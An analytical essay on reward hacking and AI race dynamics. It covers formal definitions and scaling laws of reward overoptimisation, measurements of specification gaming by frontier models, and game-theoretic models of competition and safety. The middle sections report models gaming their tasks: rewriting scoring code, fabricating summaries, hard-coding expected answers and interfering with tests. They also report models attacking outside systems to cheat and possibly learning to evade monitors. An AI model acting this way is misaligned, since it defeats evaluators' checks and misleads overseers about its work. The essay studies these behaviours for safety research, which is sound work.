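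Suppose policy π′ is better than policy π under the true reward, but the proxy ranks π higher. Training that moves from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. If the robot gets credit only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it gets credit for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot always or never cleans a given room. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room each day. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten is worth an average of 1.9 rooms a day to the owner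 but earns only 0.9 in credit, while cleaning just the attic every day earns 1 in credit and is worth only one room a day.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent may use any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't change this. Nearly every realistic proxy is therefore hackable.

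This result is weaker than it sounds because one wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach them. A reward for washing dishes is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also leaves out how much true reward the agent loses and how long training takes to reach the bad policy.

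Laidlaw and colleagues later gave a less strict definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before optimisation. Hacking then means that the policy with the highest possible proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The definition compares only these two policies, so it doesn't describe what happens at the intermediate levels of optimisation where a developer would stop.

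### A widening gap can be harmless

"The measure comes apart from what people wanted" could mean that the gap between proxy and true reward grows, or that the true reward falls. The first can happen without the second. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show this with a proxy that equals true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the average true quality of outputs with proxy score p is

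p · Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If true value and scoring error have equal variances, outputs that score 2 are worth 1 on average, and outputs that score 10 are worth 5. The gap between score and true value grows from 1 to 5, but choosing the higher score is still right.

The true reward falls only if the proxy goes wrong in a particular way at high scores. For example, if longer answers were better in all the data behind the proxy, it may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues think that this kind of failure, in which optimisation moves outputs away from that data, caused most of the decline in their experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an imperfect but harmless proxy, which overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

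### Where the curve turns

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 series. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then optimise a language model to score well with the reward model. Checking the true reward throughout would take many human judgments, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), whose scores they treated as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

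They then optimised language models against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the optimised policy π had moved from the initial one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

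KL = average of ln(π(y) / π_init(y)) over answers y drawn from π

This is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the model produces answers that the initial model would rarely have given. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward, measured from the initial model's average, closely followed

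- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Each method has its own α and β. The turning point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so

d* = α/(2β)

For reinforcement learning it is α − β ln d − β, so ln d* = α/β − 1 and

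d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n turning point is d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL (nats) | d | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from 147 samples to 1,000 reduces the gain by 5 percent, and it takes 24 million samples to eliminate the gain entirely.

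With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning formula turns at d* = e³, about 20, or roughly 400 nats. This later turning point doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer, because it uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing methods by KL. The reinforcement learning formula is also more sensitive to β, so a modest error in measuring β would badly misplace its turning point. If β is 0.20 instead of 0.25, that point moves from 20 to 55, while the best-of-n turning point moves only from 2 to 2.5.

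These formulas predict more than a direction. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. They also found that β falls smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, so optimisation can go further against a better proxy before it starts to do harm. When they briefly compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both peaked at almost the same KL. This is some evidence that a more capable model doesn't necessarily overoptimise sooner, though two sizes are too few to settle it.

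The reinforcement learning formula also worked outside the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. But Gao and colleagues thought their laws might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy. The 2022 models could not do this, but current models can, as the measurements below show.

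### Turning nats into years

The turning point, d*, is measured in distance, so converting it to calendar time requires knowing how fast d grows during training. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If each step adds c to d and a developer runs r steps a day, the true reward peaks after d*/(cr) days. With made-up values of c = 0.01, r = 1,000 and d* = 20, the peak comes after two days.

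That is a point within one training run. The developer can stop before it, and the next run starts again from d = 0. A forecast over years would need trends in two distances: how far developers optimise each new model, and how far they could optimise it before the true reward fell. If both distances double every year, overoptimisation gets no worse. The directional claim holds everything else fixed, including the proxy, but developers keep improving their proxies.

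Retraining the reward model during a run also moves the turning point. Gao and colleagues work out what happens if a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with fresh feedback at each stage:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Setting the slope to zero gives d* = k · exp(α/β − 1), so four stages allow four times the distance that one stage does. This formula assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across stages. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages get too short.

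Even with all these numbers, we could predict only when a model would start getting worse at its job, for example by scoring lower on helpfulness. To argue that a flawed reward would lead to a dangerous system, we would also need the further steps in the argument about power-seeking.

### How much further more data lets developers go

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, a policy chooses among answers whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It can move at most K nats from the initial policy, and it learns about the rewards from M pairwise comparisons. They prove that

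gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They also construct a case that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. The scarcer of the two resources, optimisation or data, therefore sets the limit. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with ln(pM), since pushing further risks optimising for the proxy's errors.

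Under that rule, doubling the data allows only 0.69 more nats, which is enough to double the number of samples in best-of-n sampling. But going from 4 nats to 16, which doubles d, takes about 163,000 times as much data. If developers raise d steadily, they will soon pass the turning point even if they keep adding comparisons of the same kind. To avoid that, they would need better reward models or fresh feedback during training.

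The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true reward that Aouad and colleagues could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M). This curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the labels were exact, and about 95 to 96 percent when noise flipped about a third of them. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost as well with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones. We can be confident that the returns diminish steeply, but less confident about the exact formula.

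Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed set of answers. They didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning or collect human judgments. The theorem caps the gain in true reward, but it doesn't imply that the true reward falls if a developer keeps optimising, since the reward could level off instead.

### One hacking threshold, or several

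*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The paper studies methods such as best-of-n sampling, which choose among a model's answers without retraining it, and examines whether the true reward can change direction more than once.

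Under their theorem, the true reward can change direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They rescale proxy scores to be uniform between 0 and 1, and assume that more optimisation shifts probability towards higher scores in a regular way, as best-of-n sampling does. The only condition they place on the true reward is that it is bounded.

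The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose answers are really worth 1 if their proxy score is between 0.4 and 0.6 or between 0.98 and 0.99, and worth 0 otherwise. The average true reward from best-of-n sampling is then

0.6ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.98ⁿ

This is 0.22 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 8, climbs to 0.25 near n = 69, and then falls towards zero. It has two peaks, although the example meets all the theorem's conditions. The proof relies on a result about functions that stay fixed as n changes, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

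For best-of-n sampling, the conclusion does hold if true quality, as a function of the proxy score, rises to a single peak and then falls. That is plausible for a proxy with one main flaw, such as overrating long answers, but less so for a proxy with several unrelated flaws that show up at different scores. With several flaws, a developer can't be sure that a fall in true quality will continue or that a recovery will last.

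Even where there is only one threshold, the theorem doesn't locate it. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a better grader that is too expensive to use all the time. Without such a grader, a developer knows the shape of the curve but can't tell where the model is on it.

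### Abrupt shifts

The curves so far are smooth, so measuring the early part gives a reasonable chance of predicting the rest. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where the early part doesn't predict the rest. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents on these proxies, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

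As agents grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly when agents reached a certain size and switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped car could not continue their journey.

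The other four proxies did no such harm over the sizes tested, so the directional claim failed, or at least hadn't yet come true, in almost half the cases. Where it held, the drop was hard to predict from the trend among smaller agents. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends can't predict every case.

This is consistent with the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues, who averaged over many prompts. If performance collapses on each prompt at a different level of optimisation, the average can still decline smoothly, so a smooth average is reassuring only if no single task matters much.

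A gradual process can also produce an abrupt shift. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets the highest possible score. Best-of-n sampling returns such an answer whenever the sample contains one. The chance of that is 1 percent with 100 samples, 10 percent with 1,000 and 63 percent with 10,000. A tester who stopped at 100 would probably have seen nothing wrong. To predict the rise, the tester would need to know that the exploit exists and how rare it is, and could not learn either from the average score at 100 samples.

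### How often current models do it

In the experiments above, researchers controlled the amount of optimisation and measured the true reward. Outsiders can't see how today's commercial models are trained, so they count how often the finished model games a task.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings with an easy exploit. In one, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the checker looks only at the format of the answers. The model games the task if it makes up a summary of an article that doesn't exist. In another, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and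 Opus 4, did it least. All three came out in 2025, so the ranking may not hold for the developers' current models.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it given reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The trained version gamed more in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. At those rates, a model that gamed 10 percent of the time before the training would do so 13 to 27 percent of the time after it. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others, perhaps because so much of this training uses coding problems. This is the best evidence here for a directional claim about present-day training, but it compares models only before and after, and the researchers leave open whether the rate climbs smoothly during training or jumps.

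Letting a model reason more had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable effort gamed more at high effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot.

A year earlier, in June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described OpenAI's o3 rewriting the code that scored its work, or tracing through the scoring program to find the answer. o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in at least 30 percent of runs, and on one task it did so in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have gamed RE-Bench more because it could see the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder.

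Instructions made little difference when METR added various requests to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, reproduces the results. O3 planned to game the task in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when asked not to cheat, and 95 percent when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs, a measured rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 92 percent, so these differences could easily be chance.

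Rogero's review, from September 2026, collects many later measurements. Some of them appear here beside METR's.

| Where | Model | Rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HCAST software tasks | o3 | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| RE-Bench research tasks | o3 | at least 30% of runs | METR |
| Early version of MirrorCode, a coding test | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| SWE-bench Pro, a coding test | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% of successful solutions | Rogero |
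| Real coding sessions with users | Various | nearly 2% severe | Rogero |

The percentages in the table are shares of different things, so they do not show that gaming rose sharply between 2025 and 2026 and then fell sharply once real users were involved. The 63 percent figure covers only successes, including any solution that the model looked up instead of working out. The 2 percent figure covers only flagrant or highly consequential cases of overstating success or weakening oversight. The 80 percent figure covers attempts to cheat, including any that failed, on an early version of a single test.

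Studies that compare several models disagree about whether more capable models game more. As Rogero summarises them, the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. ImpossibleBench, a set of tests that no honest solution can pass, showed the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, showed less gaming by more capable models. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set-up. Rogero calls the results mixed on how often models game, but sees a clearer rise in how sophisticated the gaming is. In one July 2026 incident, OpenAI models attacked outside companies' systems, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Rogero also cites EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, as evidence that coding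 agents cheat by writing the expected answers into their code or by interfering with the tests.

### Tendency, ability and harder tasks

A measured rate mixes several things together. We can write it as

measured rate = A × T × D

where A is the share of runs in which the model could find a working exploit, T is the share of those in which it uses one, and D is the share of such cases that evaluators detect. A is ability and T is tendency. If A doubles while T halves, the measured rate stays the same, even though the model has changed a great deal.

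Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made their exploits easy so that the rates would mostly reflect models' tendency to cheat. Some models without the extra reinforcement learning still struggled to make progress on the more complicated tasks, which left them no chance to cheat, so part of the measured increase may be an increase in ability. Because the exploits were easy, the tests could also miss more complex cheating by stronger models.

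METR also asked o3 ten times whether an exploit it had just planned fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Older systems, like the agent in the boat race, had no representation of what their designers wanted, but o3 could report what users wanted and cheated anyway. Making models better at understanding instructions therefore won't be enough to stop specification gaming.

Detection is also uncertain. METR tried two methods on runs from an earlier Claude model. An AI monitor found four cases and a check for suspiciously high scores found three, with two in common. METR warns that if developers penalise models whenever a monitor catches them, the models may learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. D and the measured rate would then fall even though the models were still gaming.

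Task difficulty can also produce a false decline. Suppose two models have the same tendency to game tasks. Each games 40 percent of the tasks it can't solve honestly and none of the others.

| Model and test | Tasks it can't solve honestly | Gaming rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model, old test | 50% | 20% |
| Newer model, old test | 10% | 4% |
| Newer model, harder test | 50% | 20% |

Gaming falls by four-fifths on the old test only because the newer model has less need to cheat there. Rogero reports this kind of effect in practice: in a benchmark by Thaman (2026), models that didn't game the standard tasks sometimes started again on harder versions, and METR saw similar results in 2026. People also tend to give better models harder work, so the third row may be a better guide to actual use than the second.

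A real decline would mean less gaming on tasks that are equally hard for each model, with equally tempting exploits and equally good detection. The large drop in sandbox escapes between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 could be a real decline, but to confirm it we would need to know how often each model had a legitimate way to finish the task.

The published rates don't support a trend line. They come from different tasks, definitions and detectors, and comparisons across models conflict on whether more capable models game more often. To measure a trend, researchers could run every new model on tasks that it fails about half the time when it doesn't game them, have people check a random sample of the runs that the monitor doesn't flag, and report ability and tendency separately. Forecasts of capability could then help predict ability, but tendency depends on how developers train their models.

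Such a project would also need enough runs to detect a change in the rate. An evaluator needs about 6,700 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.7 to 0.35 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a fall from 30 to 15 percent takes only about 120 runs of each model, so evaluators would need far fewer runs on hard tasks with tempting exploits than on ordinary ones.

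## Racing as a static game: what competition does to risk, without a clock

A developer that catches its model gaming tests can delay the release and fix the problem. According to the racing argument, competition makes this less likely because a rival may finish first in the meantime. The usual conclusion is directional, that fiercer competition reduces spending on safety and raises the chance of disaster.

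The simplest version of the racing argument only ranks outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries that could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task. Each country does best by racing alone, next best if neither races, worse if both race, and worst by holding back alone. Racing is therefore the better choice for each country whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. The paper scores the four outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 0, but warns readers to rely only on the order. To find out how much danger racing adds, we need to know what developers gain and lose by cutting corners.

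### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this kind. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

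Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The weight μ sets how much capability adds to a team's score. Dropping all precautions adds 1 point, so if μ is 5, the most capable team possible gets 5 more points from capability than the least capable, five times the most a team can gain by dropping precautions.

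Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In the symmetric equilibrium all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain is ε · es/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n on average.

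In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/μ = 1/n, and therefore

s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. Adding teams raises it because each team then expects less harm from cutting corners, while the gain from doing so doesn't depend on n. A team with many rivals will probably lose, and then the poor safety of its own AI never matters.

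If every team's capability is public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the top two. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It prefers this to letting the leader win if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, capped at 1. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1.

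With μ = 1, averaging over the possible capabilities gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### What the percentages leave out

These magnitudes hold only inside the model. They are sensitive to e and μ, and nothing in the model measures either. With two teams, μ = 1 and no information, the risk is zero at an enmity (e) of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.6 and 50 percent at 1. Measuring e would require finding out how bad a developer's leaders think a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. Measuring μ would require comparing the spread of ability among developers with the lead a developer could gain by dropping its precautions.

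The model has no time variable. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the team with the highest score wins. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium, and they mention that a dynamic process could replace the jump straight to equilibrium. They don't model that process, so their results don't show how quickly safety would fall.

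The percentages are also conditional on someone building the AI. To turn one into a dated claim, we would multiply it by the probability that the AI is built by a given year. If there were a 40 percent chance of that by 2035, a 50 percent risk on arrival would mean a 20 percent chance of disaster from the first such AI by then. But competition may also change the arrival date, which the model can't represent.

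*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes both effects in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous on arrival. Giving each firm more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on danger changes sign at a critical market size. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A policy could therefore bring AGI forward and make it safer on arrival, and we couldn't tell whether it raised the chance of disaster by 2035 without knowing the size of both effects.

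### When more teams or more openness reduce the risk

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, reducing enmity (e) or giving capability more weight (μ) never raises the risk, but adding teams can raise or lower it. If each team knows only its own capability, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The risk falls because only teams of low capability cut corners, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the more capable of two. Each team does become more reckless with more rivals, since teams cut corners below a capability of 1.5 when there are two teams and below 3 when there are five. At μ = 1, this added recklessness outweighs the benefit of a stronger leading team, so adding teams raises the risk. The effect changes sign at a μ of about 3.8.

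The effect of information is also uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities, and concluded that information about them can be hazardous. In their model, however, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. For two states, it is

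1/(1 + exp(−m · lead))

where the lead is the difference between their scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. The original rule is the limit as m goes to infinity.

Revealing capabilities then has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. In an example with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. Having no information is still at least as safe as private information, but real developers can hardly choose to know nothing about their own abilities.

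Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, the Americans sped up their satellite programme after the public launch of Sputnik showed that a close rival had beaten them. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and nobody measured m in either.

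They admit that m is hard to quantify, and suggest looking at how certain people are about the path to the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, which they take as a sign that the race had become more decisive. If other races develop in the same way, openness helps early on and does harm near the end. This gives the order of the two stages but not when the first gives way to the second. They suggest a dynamic version of the model as future work.

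Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so total safety falls. In a summary of the work, they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### Whether a bigger catastrophe deters

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives conditions under which a severe enough danger could stop the race. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance of being first is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose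 c because of the added danger.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4, one country's expected payoffs are:

| Its choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6 | 4 − c |
| Accelerate | 8 − c | 6 − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating pays only when c is below 2. In general, mutual restraint is stable when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A large enough shared danger therefore makes restraint stable. Racing remains stable too. If the rival accelerates, c appears in both rows and cancels, so accelerating is better by 2 points however large c is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

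Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter. Two players can each deploy AGI at any moment, and its value V changes continuously. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader gets the rest. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

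- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of leading, (1 − 2S)πV − I. The shared loss has cancelled. The advantage is zero when V reaches

V_P = I/((1 − 2S)π)

Players in Tan's game deploy at this point because either one can act just before the other. In the one-shot version of the RAND game, each country chooses once without seeing the other's choice. Take I = 10, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 100 in Tan's game, and suppose one player plans to deploy when V reaches 60. Its rival does better by deploying at 59, because leading there yields 19.5 more than following. The first player then has a reason to deploy at 58, and so on down to 20, where leading has no advantage.

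Deploying at 20 has an expected payoff of −50, and the expected payoff is positive only above 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". Raising D from 100 to 1,000 moves the region's upper end from 120 to 1,020 and leaves the lower end at 20.

The cancellation depends on what a player thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following, so somebody deploys either way. If a player could rely on its rival never to deploy, it would get zero by leaving AGI alone and lose 30.5 on average by deploying at 59. A larger D would then deter it. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while this model describes a race already under way, where players assume their rival will accelerate. The two models therefore give the same answer when a rival is certain to go ahead, and the dispute is over whether that certainty is justified.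 Tan's evidence is that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction, but the two countries could also have done so because their leaders didn't believe the warnings.

A bigger catastrophe can even encourage racing. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.45, it has an extra reason to go first. The value at which it deploys falls from 20 to 10 when D = 100, and to zero when D = 200. So a larger shared loss can deter racing, leave it unaffected or encourage it, depending on what each side believes about the other.

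A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that it would have to be 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, to delay deployment until the two players' combined expected payoff is positive. No developer could put up that much as collateral, and Tan calls the results on liability "directional rather than prescriptive".

### How people respond in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of this on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all earnings from the task, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

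Players took unsafe options about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Tan's cancellation can't explain this, because the risk was private and a player's setback didn't harm the rival. A rival's previous move predicted behaviour better. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times higher if the rival had just played unsafe. This supports the idea that racing depends on what people expect of their rivals, but Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned the analysis in advance and don't present it as proof of cause. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the effect of race position after two safe moves was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. The experiment kept the level of competition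 fixed, so it doesn't show whether more competition would have made players choose unsafe options more often.

### Adding time without getting a date

Abraham and colleagues also study a race in rounds. In one version, each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, and in every round there is a probability p that it doesn't. The countries earn interim rewards while they wait: C each if both keep to the baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is stable when

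(1 − p) · ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < p · (C − F)

They list a high p, meaning that AGI is probably many rounds away, among the conditions that help restraint. In the example above, this is right only if c is below 2. If c is 3, fear of catastrophe holds the countries back, and that fear deters them more when AGI is likely to arrive this round. So AGI getting closer can strengthen or weaken restraint, depending on c. If p is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average, which is two and a half years if a round lasts three months and ten years if it lasts a year.

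Tan's model has continuous time, but it doesn't give a date either. The value of AGI follows a random path with a growth rate and a volatility, but neither appears in the formula for V_P. Tan derives that formula from the payoffs at the moment of deployment, notes that it would be the same for other kinds of path, and leaves the best time to deploy for later research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the set-up to any number of players and still has them deploy when the value crosses a threshold, but a threshold alone isn't enough to give a date.

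We can fill in the rest with made-up numbers. Suppose V starts at 5 and grows steadily, with I = 10 and S = 0. In Tan's model, the chance π that AGI is safe rises with the time t spent on safety research, as π = 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the rate of learning. The players deploy when πV reaches 10.

| Growth rate of V, per year | Learning rate λ, per year | Time until deployment | Chance of disaster |
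| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 years | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 years | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.7 years | 69% |

The first two races have the same chance of disaster, although one takes five times as long. With the starting value and cost fixed, the chance of disaster depends on how fast value grows relative to safety learning, while the date depends on their actual speeds. Between the second and third races, slower safety learning more than doubles the chance of disaster. It also delays deployment by a year and a half, because an AGI that is less likely to be safe is a less valuable prize. The size of the catastrophe, D, doesn't affect any of these figures.

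## Racing with a clock: models that give months and hazard rates

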